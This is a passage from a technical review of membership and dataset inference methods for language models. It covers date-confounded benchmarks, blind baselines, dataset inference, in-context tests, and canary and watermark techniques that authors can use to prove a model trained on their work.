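The gap between 0.83 and 0.55 for GPT-4o points to a much larger problem. If all the members are old and all the non-members are new, a test can appear to detect training data when it is only separating the texts by date or topic. An excerpt about a 2025 election, for example, can't come from 2016.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the date difference by using the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile. Part of the Pile was set aside at random for testing, so members and non-members came from the same sources and years. They tried five scores based on log-probabilities, including the loss and Min-K%, on models with up to 12 billion parameters. Outside computer code, no AUC exceeded 0.6, and most were close to 0.5.

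They then kept the same Wikipedia members but replaced the non-members with articles created from August 2023 onwards. For the largest model, the AUC of the best score rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model and its training had not changed.

Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Dataset Inference*, ran an even more direct check using WikiMIA, the benchmark that Min-K%'s inventors had built from Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 and after the start of 2023. Min-K% had an AUC of about 0.7 on this benchmark with Pythia. Maini and colleagues then replaced the older texts with Wikipedia passages from the Pile's held-out portion, which Pythia had never trained on. Neither group now contained any training data, so the correct AUC was 0.5. Min-K% still scored 0.7, rating the older group as more likely to be training data.

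*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows that a classifier can do well on these benchmarks without ever querying the model. One of the paper's classifiers looks for dates in the text and guesses "member" if none is later than 2022. At a 5% false positive rate, it identified 52.3% of WikiMIA's members, while the best published attack identified 43.2%. Another classifier, which used word counts, reached 94.7%. Classifiers of this kind beat the best reported attacks on all eight benchmarks the paper examined, one of which consisted of images with captions.

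One of those benchmarks imitated the data in Meeus, Jain and colleagues (2024), *Did the Neurons Read your Book?*, which had reported an AUC of 0.86 for whole books. The benchmark took books from Project Gutenberg, a free online library, and used those added after the model's release as non-members. At a 1% false-positive rate, the published attack identified 18.8% of members, while the blind classifier identified 55.1%.

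Several of the same researchers later criticised this design. In *SoK* (2024), Meeus, Shilov and colleagues trained word-count classifiers on six benchmarks used in more than ten papers, including their own. These classifiers often had a higher AUC than the attacks, again without access to a model. They list SaMIA among the affected methods because its inventors had tested it on WikiMIA.

Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. One such test used physics, mathematics and computing papers posted to a public archive in February 2023 as members, and papers from March as non-members. At a 1% false positive rate, the best attack found only 2.5% of members, and a blind rule based on a few words found 2.7%. Papers from March were about 25 times more likely to mention GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, or to contain a code from a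 computer vision conference's template.

A blind classifier's success shows that the benchmark can't distinguish an attack that detects training from one that detects dates, but it doesn't prove that an attack relies on dates. Duan and colleagues also point out that recognising text from after a model's cutoff is a realistic task with practical uses. It is of little use to an author, though, because the disputed articles are older than the cutoff, and the attacks barely work on those. An auditor who sets the threshold with texts from after the cutoff won't know the false-positive rate for older ones, which is one reason some researchers argue that such tests can't serve as proof.

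### Do the methods of 2025 and 2026 avoid this problem?

WikiMIA-25 has the same design as WikiMIA but a wider gap between the dates of its member and non-member texts, more than eight years instead of six. A blind classifier, which sees only the texts and never queries the model, would therefore probably do very well on it.

The prefixes may make this problem worse. In WPMIA's tests on commercial models, the member prefix consists of texts from 2015 and 2016, and the non-member prefix consists of texts from 2025. The score compares how predictable an excerpt is after each prefix. Seven passages about 2025 make a new excerpt about 2025 easier to predict, even if the model remembers none of these texts. The score could therefore separate members from non-members entirely by date.

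Without prefixes, WPMIA and SimMIA did only slightly better than chance. On WikiMIA with Pythia-6.9B, WPMIA's estimated log-probability alone had an AUC between 0.55 and 0.62, depending on excerpt length. Adding the two prefixes raised it to about 0.85. SimMIA's AUC on 32-word excerpts fell from 0.70 to 0.57 when the prefix was removed.

Yi and Li, studying a different question, replaced SimMIA's usual prefix of recent Wikipedia texts with texts from other sources. One of these sources was held-out Wikipedia passages from the Pile, which were genuine non-members from the same site, only older and less focused on events. With these passages, the AUC dropped from between 0.70 and 0.75 to between 0.50 and 0.52, which is no better than guessing. Yi and Li describe the outcome as a loss of accuracy with prefixes from outside the domain, even though these passages also came from Wikipedia. The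 prefix therefore seems to work because it resembles the non-members in date and subject, and not simply because the model hasn't seen it.

When Niu and colleagues swapped three of the seven texts in each prefix, the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.49, and they infer that WPMIA depends on a meaningful contrast between members and non-members. In WikiMIA, however, members and non-members also differ in age, so the swap removes both contrasts. Correctly labelled prefixes made of computer code gave an AUC of only 0.57. Their best evidence against the date explanation comes from artificial prefixes written by language models, which needed no known members or recent articles and still gave 0.75. That makes WPMIA less dependent on the prefixes' dates, but the excerpts under test still differed in date.

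Both papers also report good results on MIMIR, a benchmark that Duan and colleagues assembled from the Pile. These results don't settle the objection, even though MIMIR's members and non-members come from the same period, because both teams used a version that keeps only non-members that share few seven-word sequences with the training data. That filter makes the non-members unusual. For the same 6.9-billion-parameter model on biomedical papers, the plain loss had an AUC of 0.50 with the original non-members and 0.78 with the filtered ones in Yi and Li's test. Duan and colleagues had applied the filter to demonstrate this effect, and had warned that they were not recommending it for benchmarks. The filter therefore makes it hard to interpret SimMIA's average AUC of about 0.70 on that version, where the plain loss averaged 0.74.

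Hallinan and colleagues tested coverage on ordinary held-out data. It scored 0.53 or 0.54 on the Pile with four Pythia models, and between 0.52 and 0.54 on Dolma, another open corpus, with the OLMo models. They also built a harder benchmark, WikiMIA-2024 Hard, which pairs two versions of the same text. The pairing removes most differences of topic, though some differences of date remain. The results of 0.55 to 0.64 there are probably closer to what an author could expect than anything on WikiMIA-24.

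The high scores on BookMIA probably reflect some real memorisation, because its members came from books that earlier researchers had found GPT models could recall. That selection also makes the scores a poor guide to results on an ordinary novel. A blind word-count classifier also had an AUC of 0.91 on BookMIA, equal to the best that coverage achieved on any version of GPT-3.5.

An auditor could repeat Maini and colleagues' swap on a commercial model by collecting text from 2015 and 2016 that has never been online, such as old drafts or internal newsletters. If a test flagged many of these as members of the training data, its apparent success on public text from those years would be largely due to the text's age. The comparison would need care because newsletters and encyclopedias are written in different styles.

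### Why one text leaves a weak trace

Single-text tests will remain inaccurate, even with better benchmarks, if the model has retained almost nothing specific to the text. A 300-token article is about one part in 33 billion of a ten-trillion-token corpus, and developers usually train on most of their data only about once. Each article changes the weights slightly, and billions of other changes follow.

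Duan and colleagues measured both effects. They tested Pythia models at several points in training, using members the models had seen recently. After the first few thousand steps, the attacks became less accurate as the models trained on more data. With another family of models, trained on subsets of C4, the attacks became steadily more accurate as the number of passes over the data increased. Removing duplicates from the training data made the attacks less accurate. Larger models were somewhat easier to attack, but the best score's AUC on the Pile as a whole rose only from 0.51 at 160 million parameters to 0.56 at 12 billion.

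It is also not always clear what counts as a member. News agencies' stories appear on hundreds of sites, and legal documents repeat the same clauses. Duan and colleagues measured what share of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's held-out texts also appear in its training portion. The average was 41% for biomedical papers, 62% for legal opinions and 77% for code. A model may have been trained on most of an article's text even if its developer never used that particular copy.

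A test can also miss a near-copy of a training text. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training texts with similar ones and tested the altered texts. With the threshold set to flag 10% of texts that were not in the training data, the score that uses a second model flagged 8.2% of the altered Wikipedia texts and 4.0% of the altered scientific papers, so a near-copy was less likely to be flagged than a text the model had never seen. This matters because a developer's cleaning software may have altered a text before training, and an author will probably test the original.

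How well could the best possible attacker do? Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known attacks, LiRA. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text in question and some without it, and records the loss $\ell$ of each on the text. These losses form two distributions, and the score is the ratio

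$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p(\ell(x) \mid x \text{ in the training data})}{p(\ell(x) \mid x \text{ not in the training data})}$$

evaluated at the loss of the model under test. This corrects for how difficult each text is, since the attacker has seen what its loss looks like either way. The method is so expensive that earlier researchers had applied it only to small models and datasets. Hayes and Shumailov ran it on models of GPT-2's design with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, with reference models trained on more than 20 billion tokens of C4. The attack did better than chance, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7.

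An outside auditor of a commercial model has no log-probabilities for the text and can't train dozens of copies of the model. WPMIA's score of 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat, from ten guesses per word, is therefore surprisingly high. Commercial models are much larger than those Hayes and Shumailov tested and may retain more, and their developers may repeat Wikipedia several times during training, so 0.7 isn't a strict ceiling. Still, the difference in dates more likely explains most of WPMIA's score.

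Single-text tests work better on data that a model has seen many times, such as famous books or fine-tuning data, which developers often train on repeatedly. Hallinan and colleagues' coverage score had an AUC between 0.72 and 0.85 on the fine-tuning data of TÜLU, a family of open assistants. These figures may also be too high, because the non-members came from other instruction datasets that TÜLU's developers decided not to use, and datasets often differ in style. If a model read an ordinary article only once, the evidence in that single text is usually too weak to detect. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that membership inference works on large language models only when the auditor tests many documents together.

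## Does testing a whole dataset work better than testing single texts?

Pooling many texts can turn a trace that is too weak to detect in any one of them into strong evidence. Suppose that training on a collection raises its texts' membership scores by an average of 0.1 standard deviations, which is small compared with how much scores vary from text to text. If the scores follow bell curves, the AUC for single texts is only 0.53. But random variation largely cancels out in an average. For $n$ suspect texts and $n$ comparison texts, the expected difference between the two averages, in units of its own random variation, is

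$$z = d\,\sqrt{n/2}$$

where $d$ is the shift in standard deviations. With 1,000 texts on each side, $z$ is about 2.2, and chance alone would produce a value that high about once in 80 tests. With 5,000 on each side, $z$ is 5, which would happen by chance about once in 3.5 million tests.

The formula gives the same $z$ whatever causes the difference. If the developer used neither collection, but the suspect texts score 0.1 standard deviations higher because they are older or cover more familiar topics, 5,000 texts on each side still give a $z$ of 5. Adding more texts makes this problem worse because smaller differences become detectable. With 20,000 texts on each side, a shift of just 0.02 standard deviations gives a $z$ of 2. Pooling can therefore rule out chance, but a well-chosen comparison set is needed to rule out date and topic as causes.

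### How dataset inference works

In Maini and colleagues' LLM Dataset Inference method, an author gives a neutral arbiter two sets of texts. The suspect set contains published texts that the developer may have used. The comparison set contains similar writing that the developer can't have seen, such as unpublished drafts.

The arbiter computes 52 features of each text from the model's log-probabilities. They include the loss, versions of Min-K%, comparisons with other models, and the change in loss after someone adds typos or swaps in synonyms. No single feature worked on every kind of text, so the arbiter uses half of each collection to fit a weighted sum,

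$$m(x) = w_1 f_1(x) + w_2 f_2(x) + \dots + w_{52} f_{52}(x)$$

with weights that bring suspect texts close to 0 and comparison texts close to 1. A t-test on the other half then checks whether the suspect texts still have a lower average. The two halves have to be separate, because with 52 features it is easy to find accidental differences in the texts used for fitting.

Maini and colleagues repeat this with ten random splits and combine the ten p-values:

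$$p = 1 - (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_{10})$$

They count a combined value below 0.1 as a detection. This is stricter than it sounds, since ten results of 0.05 combine to 0.40. Each would have to be about 0.01 for the combined value to pass.

On Pythia-12B, Maini and colleagues' method detected the training data of all 20 parts of the Pile that they tested, with no combined p-value above 0.01. It needed 1,000 texts on each side of the comparison for the hardest parts, but only about 100 for more than half of the 20. It made no false accusations when they compared two sets of held-out texts that the model had not trained on, where the lowest p-value was 0.58. That check was a little lenient, because it used only 500 texts on each side and because they chose a way of handling extreme feature values that produced no false accusations, while some others produced them with p-values as low as 0.03.

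The method requires the model's loss on each text, which the developer must provide, either voluntarily or under a court order. The comparison set must also come from the same distribution as the suspect set. The Pile meets this condition because its makers set texts aside at random. An author's drafts may not meet it, because editing changes a text before publication.

### Even one author's posts can differ too much

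Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, tested a seemingly ideal case. They shuffled 1,400 posts by one blogger and fine-tuned a small Pythia model on 450 of them. They then ran dataset inference on two groups of the remaining posts, which the model had not seen. All five versions of the test falsely identified the suspect posts as training data, with p-values of 0.002 or lower.

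The best blind classifier that Zhao and colleagues trained separated the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52 to 0.59, so it would have given little warning of the problem. They attribute the problem to small differences in topic between posts. These differences probably had such a large effect because several passages came from each post, and the t-test treats every passage as independent evidence. If 1,000 passages come from ten books, and the scores of passages from the same book have a correlation of just 0.05, the passages carry only as much information as about 170 independent ones. The t-test will then greatly overstate the certainty of its result. An author with a few long books faces this problem even if the comparison set is otherwise perfect.

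Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found similar errors with benchmarks, the public question sets that developers use to measure models. They tested three sizes of OLMo 2, which was trained on the training questions of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but not on those of two other benchmarks, MMLU and DROP. Dataset inference, using each benchmark's test questions as the comparison set, correctly flagged GSM8K. It also wrongly flagged MMLU and DROP at all three sizes, perhaps because their training and test questions differ in style or difficulty.

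### Creating a comparison set after the fact

Most authors have no suitable unpublished text, so Zhao and colleagues generate a substitute. They cut the suspect texts into passages of at most 64 tokens and fine-tune a language model on some of them. The model then generates new endings for the other passages from their beginnings. The real endings become the suspect set and the generated ones the comparison set, so the two sets match closely in topic and position.

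Generated text can mislead membership tests because it tends to be more predictable than human writing. *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations* (2025) reports that many of these tests in effect detect machine-written text. When synthetic texts replaced human-written non-members, most tests performed worse than guessing, because they rated the synthetic texts as more likely to be training data than the real members.

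This makes the comparison set look more familiar, which can cause dataset inference to miss real cases. It can also cause false positives, because the fitted weights can be negative, and then a difference in the wrong direction counts as evidence of training. Zhao and colleagues therefore allow only positive weights. They also train two classifiers to separate real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, while the other also uses the membership scores from the model under test. If the second is significantly better, those scores must contain information that isn't in the text, which suggests that the model trained on the real endings.

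On the blog posts, this gave a p-value of 0.01 for posts the model had trained on and 0.13 for posts it hadn't. On 16 parts of the Pile, it was right every time at a threshold of 0.05, but four of the 16 collections the model hadn't trained on had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09. The threshold of 0.1 that Maini and colleagues used would have wrongly flagged those four as training data.

Zarzecki and colleagues found that the method often fails on small collections. With only 2,000 documents from each source, the text generator was so poor that a classifier could tell real endings from generated ones with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9, and the method was right in 12 of 32 cases. When the comparison sets came from a generator trained on far more text, it was right in 23 of 32. A novelist might have enough text for this method, but a journalist with a few hundred articles probably doesn't.

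Across three methods and 25 models, Zarzecki and colleagues counted 201 correct results out of 335. This count overstates how informative the tests were, because many of the correct answers were "not trained on". For OLMo 2, always giving that answer would have been right in 15 of 18 cases, while the three methods were right in 12, 13 and 9. Zarzecki and colleagues ran the methods with default settings and used four membership features instead of 52, so careful tuning might have improved some results.

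### Fine-tuning as a substitute for log-probabilities

Some companies withhold a model's log-probabilities but let customers fine-tune it. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hey, That's My Data!*, use this access to run dataset inference on text outputs alone. Their method, CatShift, fine-tunes the model on part of the suspect collection and compares how it continues the remaining texts before and after. It does the same with a collection the model is known not to have seen. They expect a larger change for the suspect collection if the developer had already trained on it, because fine-tuning revives what the model had learned.

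On Pythia-410M, CatShift distinguished training collections from held-out ones with an AUC of 0.979. At a p-value threshold of 0.1, it detected 15 of the Pile's 22 parts with no false positives. On GPT-3.5, it gave a p-value of 0.00006 for books that OpenAI's models were thought to have trained on and 0.71 for newer books. Each GPT-3.5 test cost about $156 per collection.

The GPT-3.5 result is weaker evidence than it appears. The books came from BookMIA, whose members are older and more famous than its non-members. If the comparison set also consisted of recent books, only the members differed from it in age, and the test could have detected that difference instead of membership. CatShift doesn't need log-probabilities, but the auditor still needs a collection that the model hasn't seen and that matches the suspect one.

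### Testing for an author instead of a text

An author may not know which of their texts a developer collected. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2024) use fresh samples of a person's writing to test whether a model was trained on anything by that person. The samples don't have to be in the training data, because a model that has learned someone's vocabulary, subjects and turns of phrase should also predict that person's other writing better. This test depends more directly on style than any other membership test.

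For $m$ samples by one author, the score is

$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log\frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model being tested and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a similar model that hasn't trained on the author. Kandpal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-Neo models, which are small open models, and used the versions from before fine-tuning as references. They left some authors out of the fine-tuning data and measured how well the score separated included authors from excluded ones. Both groups came from the same source, which avoids the most obvious differences of date and genre.

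| Fine-tuning data | Number of "authors" | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Emails from the energy company Enron | 136 senders | 0.88 |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 0.66 |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 users | 0.56 |

The most exposed authors are those who contribute a large share of the data and write unlike everyone else. Enron's employees did both, since there were few of them and their emails contain names and signatures. Repeated phrases also make authors easier to detect. Adding the same ten-token string to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the AUC from 0.56 to 0.65. Even for Enron, the test found only 28% of the included senders at a 5% false positive rate.

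A simplified case explains why the author's share is so important. Suppose that the model has learned the mix of all authors exactly, and that the reference has learned the same mix without this author. If the author supplied a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, a text that is $r$ times as likely to come from this author as from the others has a score of

$$\log\bigl(1 + \alpha\,(r - 1)\bigr)$$

If 100 authors contributed equally to a fine-tuning set, $\alpha$ is 1/100 for each, and a highly characteristic text with $r = 100$ scores 0.69. For someone with a million tokens in a ten-trillion-token pretraining corpus, $\alpha$ is one in ten million, and an equally characteristic text scores 0.00001.

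Real models also memorise repeated passages, so an author whose work is copied often could leave a stronger trace than this. But the Enron result is little evidence about whether the test would work for an ordinary author in a pretraining corpus, because Kandpal and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and expect pretraining to be harder. They also leave open the question of how to run the test without log-probabilities.

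### Checking whether examples help

Another approach avoids a separate comparison set by giving the model examples from the suspect dataset itself. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call their version CoDeC. It measures the average log-probability of a text's tokens, then measures it again after placing another text from the same dataset in front. If $\Delta(x)$ is the second value minus the first, the score of a dataset with $N$ texts is

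$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\Delta(x_i) < 0]$$

which is simply the share of texts that the example made harder to predict. An example from an unfamiliar dataset usually helps, because it reveals the format and vocabulary. If the model already knows the dataset, the example adds little and can disturb what the model remembers.

Counting each dataset as one item, CoDeC separated training datasets from newer ones with an AUC of 0.999 across 13 open models. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign. They advise comparing several models on the same dataset, because some very varied datasets score up to 60% even when a model hasn't seen them.

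A high CoDeC score means that the model has learned this kind of text, but not necessarily from the texts being tested. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, the score was also high for MMLU questions that the model had never been trained on. In the training of OLMo 7B, scores were close to their final values after about 2% of the run, when the model could have been trained on only a small part of each source. Zarzecki and colleagues confirmed the problem on four parts of the Pile, where CoDeC flagged both the training texts and the held-out texts in every case. An auditor could use CoDeC to test whether a developer trained on material like a certain archive, but not whether the developer used one particular copy.

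### "Uncovering the Tells"

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the Tells*, adapted this idea for auditors who can't see log-probabilities. At a chosen position in a text, they give the model everything up to that point and ask for the next token. They then repeat the request with excerpts from three similar texts in the same dataset placed in front. If the excerpts turn a wrong prediction into the right one, they helped. If they turn a right prediction into a wrong one, they hurt. All other positions are ignored, and the score is

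$$S = \frac{\text{positions where context hurt}}{\text{positions where context helped or hurt}}$$

Lau and colleagues give two patent texts as examples. In one from the Pile, context helped at 2 positions and hurt at 11, for a score of 0.85. In one from 2025, it helped at 10 and hurt at 1, for a score of 0.09.

Only about 10% of positions change, so choosing them at random would spend most requests on positions that don't. The method picks positions where the preceding tokens also appear in the excerpts, starting with the longest matches. Lau and colleagues chose 16 positions per text because more barely improved the results. The AUC for single texts was 0.74 with three excerpts and 16 positions, and 0.75 with five excerpts and up to 100 positions. Each position needs two requests, so an audit of 100 texts takes at most 3,200.

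The method was tested on 11 base models with known training data. A randomised experiment was also run, in which models were fine-tuned on datasets chosen at random from a common pool. The table gives the average AUC for distinguishing training datasets from other datasets.

| Method | Access | Pretraining data, 11 base models | Random fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues' method | Text only | 0.952 | 0.858 |
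| Reproducing the text word for word | Text only | 0.732 | 0.757 |
| SimMIA | Text only | 0.674 | 0.607 |
| SaMIA | Text only | 0.562 | 0.835 |
| Share of tokens predicted correctly without context | Text only | 0.791 | 0.923 |
| Loss | Log-probabilities | 0.585 | 0.849 |
| CoDeC | Log-probabilities | 0.961 | 0.951 |

On pretraining data, the method was nearly as good as CoDeC and much better than the other text-only methods. It did worse on the two OLMo models, with AUCs of 0.859 and 0.910, though these figures are less certain because they come from only six training datasets. Much of the method's success comes from pooling texts, since the average AUC for single texts was 0.780.

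The signal mostly survived post-training. The AUC stayed the same or rose slightly for two Pythia and two RWKV models, but fell from 0.910 to 0.859 for OLMo 7B. Post-training changes what a model writes when it answers freely, but here the model only has to continue a genuine text by one token. These open models probably had much lighter post-training than a commercial assistant has.

The date objection applies here too, because most of the unseen datasets were newer than the training data. The unseen datasets also included many benchmarks, whereas the training datasets were mostly ordinary prose and code. Examples may help more with benchmark questions simply because the questions share a format. In Appendix C.7, Lau and colleagues report that a blind classifier separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.718, although it detected none of the training datasets at a 5% false positive rate.

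They then tested the objection with GSM8K and MBPP, a set of programming problems, which a blind classifier can tell apart perfectly. Both datasets scored below 0.1 when they fine-tuned a model on neither, and above 0.6 when they fine-tuned it on both. When they used only one, that dataset scored above 0.5 and the other below 0.1. This is good evidence that the score responds to training and doesn't merely reflect differences between texts.

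The randomised experiment supports the same conclusion, but the method barely beat SaMIA and did worse than simply counting correct predictions without any context. Lau and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning, which leaves much stronger traces than pretraining. That is plausible, but differences between the datasets could also explain some of the method's large lead on pretraining data.

### Audits of commercial models

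Lau and colleagues also tried the method on five commercial models, for at most $133 in total. They needed services that let customers write the beginning of the assistant's reply, so that the model would continue a text instead of responding to it. In a test, the next token was right about 73% of the time when they wrote the beginning of the reply, but less than 2% of the time with ordinary chat requests.

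They call the audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 unreliable and decline to interpret the scores. Even when the beginning of the reply was supplied, about 93% of the replies without context were in the assistant's voice, and the correct token appeared at only about 1% of positions. Opus scored a perfect 1.00 on a set of mathematics problems, but this came from three changed predictions in a single text.

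For the other three models, the scores of older public texts were close to those of texts from 2026.

| Texts | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Court opinions, from the Pile | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| MMLU questions | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Reddit posts from 2026 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| AIME mathematics problems from 2026 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

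DeepSeek-V3 was released before 2026, so it can't have trained on the newer Reddit posts, yet those posts scored higher than Wikipedia, which it almost certainly did train on. This result is more informative than those for Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because Lau and colleagues can't rule out that the developers of those two models used some of the 2026 texts.

They suggest that capable models already predict familiar text so well that context changes few predictions, which leaves little to measure. The method may become less sensitive as models improve. Some providers also no longer let customers write the beginning of a reply, and a provider could disrupt the test by slightly altering its outputs. Lau and colleagues conclude that text outputs alone can't prove that a developer used specific data.

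## Which traces prove training with a known chance of error?

An author who wants to convince a judge that a developer trained on a text has to show how often the same test would point to a developer who hadn't. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that ordinary membership tests can't supply this figure. They define it as

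$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\bigl[\,T(f, x) \in S\,\bigr]$$

where $D_0$ is the developer's corpus without the text $x$, $f$ is a model trained on that corpus, $T$ is the test's score, and $S$ is the range of scores that counts as proof. To measure it, someone would have to train the model again many times without the text. An outsider has neither the rest of the corpus nor the money.

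Researchers usually estimate the chance that a test wrongly flags a text from the share of other, unseen texts it flags, but this estimate can be badly wrong. Zhang and colleagues imagine a text that half of all models would predict well without training on it, while every model predicts the other unseen texts poorly. The test would flag none of the other texts but would wrongly flag this one half the time. Real training runs do vary in this way. *Exploring the limits of strong membership* (2025) reports that the randomness of training makes many decisions about single texts statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

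Better comparison texts help, but they have limits. An auditor can compare articles from just before and just after a model's cutoff date, but the developer may have last copied that website a year earlier and never had any of those articles. Unpublished drafts, which Maini and colleagues proposed, have a subtler flaw. Publishing a text changes what other people write, and the model may have trained on their writing. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name by lot and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A model that had never trained on the novels would still find the Harry Potter version more predictable if it had trained on the many encyclopedias, reviews and fan sites that use the name.

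The argument is convincing about proof, but membership scores can still shift the odds without a known error rate. Better statistics don't easily overcome the problem. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) offers "provable and strict" control over the share of texts that its method wrongly identifies as training data. The method uses a set of known unseen texts for calibration, so the guarantee holds only if those texts resemble the suspect texts that weren't used in training. Zhang and colleagues say an outsider can't establish this resemblance for a commercial model.

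### Planting a random string

An author can avoid the problem by making a random choice before publication. Suppose a publisher lists 1,000 random strings, draws one by lot, and hides it in the code of its web pages, where a crawler will copy it but readers won't see it. This planted string is called a canary. When a new model comes out, the publisher measures the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the developer didn't use the pages, the model may still have a lower loss on some strings than on others, but these differences have nothing to do with the draw, so the chance that the planted string has the lowest loss is 1 in 1,000.

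More generally, if the publisher claims proof whenever the planted string ranks among the top $k$ of a set $\mathcal{X}$ of equally likely strings, then

$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

This holds for any model and any corpus, because the randomness comes from the publisher's draw.

The bound holds only if the draw is random, so a sceptical court would want a dated record of the list and the result. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody quotes it or writes about it. The bound applies to a single test, so a publisher who checks 20 models at 1 in 1,000 each has about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm. A positive result shows only that the string reached the training data, perhaps through someone else's copy of the page.

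A low false-positive rate helps little if the model hasn't memorized the string. In *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) studied how often a publisher must repeat it. In their small test models, longer strings were easier to detect, and adding the string to more documents improved detection up to about 200 documents. They also tried a version that readers can't see, which replaces letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets.

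For a test at full scale, Wei and colleagues used strings that were already in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. The strings were hashes, long random-looking codes that software computes from files and that often appear in programmers' forum posts. They compared BLOOM's loss on these hashes with its loss on random codes of the same length, and could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least about 90 times. One 128-character hash stood out by about ten standard deviations after only 12 occurrences, while two others left weak traces despite many occurrences because these were all in the same document. BLOOM's corpus had 341 billion tokens, about a thirtieth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Wei and colleagues found that more training data weakens the trace and a larger model strengthens it, so 90 is only a rough guide for current models.

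Small models trained on a lot of data are much harder to audit. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that planted machine-generated sequences in public-domain books. A partner team then trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens, including those books. Short and medium-length sequences were undetectable even after 100 repetitions. Sequences of 100 tokens, repeated 1,000 times in a book, were detected with an AUC of 0.748. That many repetitions add 100,000 tokens, which would roughly double the length of the average book in the experiment (about 98,000 tokens), so the trap is practical only where a publisher can hide it. Even then, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a trap would rank among the top 5% of its alternatives only about a quarter of the time.

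These tests all compare losses, so they need log-probabilities. With text-only access, the publisher can only check whether the model writes out the string, which requires much stronger memorisation.

### Planted traces that appear in text alone

Cui, Wei and colleagues plant invented facts instead in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025). Their main example is the Heritage Pie, a dessert from Argentina made with pheasant, okra and papaya. An auditor can ask the model about it. If whoever plants the facts draws each of the four details at random from a list of 50, a model that hasn't learned them has one chance in $50^4$, or 6.25 million, of getting all four right in a single attempt.

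Cui and colleagues continued training OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens of ordinary text and 1,000 documents about the invented pie, then trained it to answer quiz questions. The model gave the right details 76.5% of the time, nearly 16 standard deviations above the result for random combinations. Filters that remove duplicates did not catch the documents, because each was worded differently. A filter designed to find planted text caught random strings and repeated passages but not the invented facts.

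Varied wording involves a trade-off, since it made the facts somewhat harder for the model to learn when there were few documents. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a compromise in which an author plants near-copies of one sequence. The larger doubt is whether authors could plant enough text. The pie documents made up roughly half a percent of the text in that stage of training. The same share of a ten-trillion-token corpus would be 50 billion tokens, which few authors could supply. Cui and colleagues also found that the trace weakened as the corpus grew.

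Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, mark a dataset using 250 secret pairs of common words, chosen at random. A language model lightly edits the dataset so that the two words of a pair appear in the same item more often. To test a suspect model, they ask it for 20,000 question-and-answer items and measure how strongly each pair's words occur together, compared with the original dataset. They then compare the share of secret pairs that rise above a threshold with the share of all other pairs that do. If 10% of all possible pairs pass, about 25 of the 250 secret pairs should pass by chance, and 40 or more would pass in only about one in 500 random draws.

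As with canaries, this calculation holds for any model because the draw was random. In 60 runs with four open models and three benchmarks, Huang and colleagues detected their watermark 58 times at a 5% false-positive rate, while two earlier text-only methods succeeded 36 and 10 times. Their method still worked when the marked text was less than 5% of the fine-tuning data. However, conditions were favourable because fine-tuning included three passes over 1,000 marked questions. It is unknown whether the watermark could still be detected if the marked text were part of a pretraining corpus.

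A method's stated error rate needs checking too. Huang and colleagues ran STAMP, an earlier watermark test based on log-probabilities, on models that had never trained on the marked data. Its false alarm rate was sometimes higher than the stated rate.

### Passages recited from memory

Planting a trace doesn't help an author whose work is already online. The best evidence that author can hope for is that the model reproduces the work. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the field's usual minimum for this as 50 tokens, or about 37 words, matched exactly or nearly so.

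Both length and unpredictability matter. Suppose a model that hasn't trained on a passage would give each correct token a probability of one half. It would produce 50 correct tokens in a row about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. If the passage is a standard legal notice and each token has a probability of 95%, the figure is $0.95^{50}$, or about 8%. Zhang and colleagues express the same idea as

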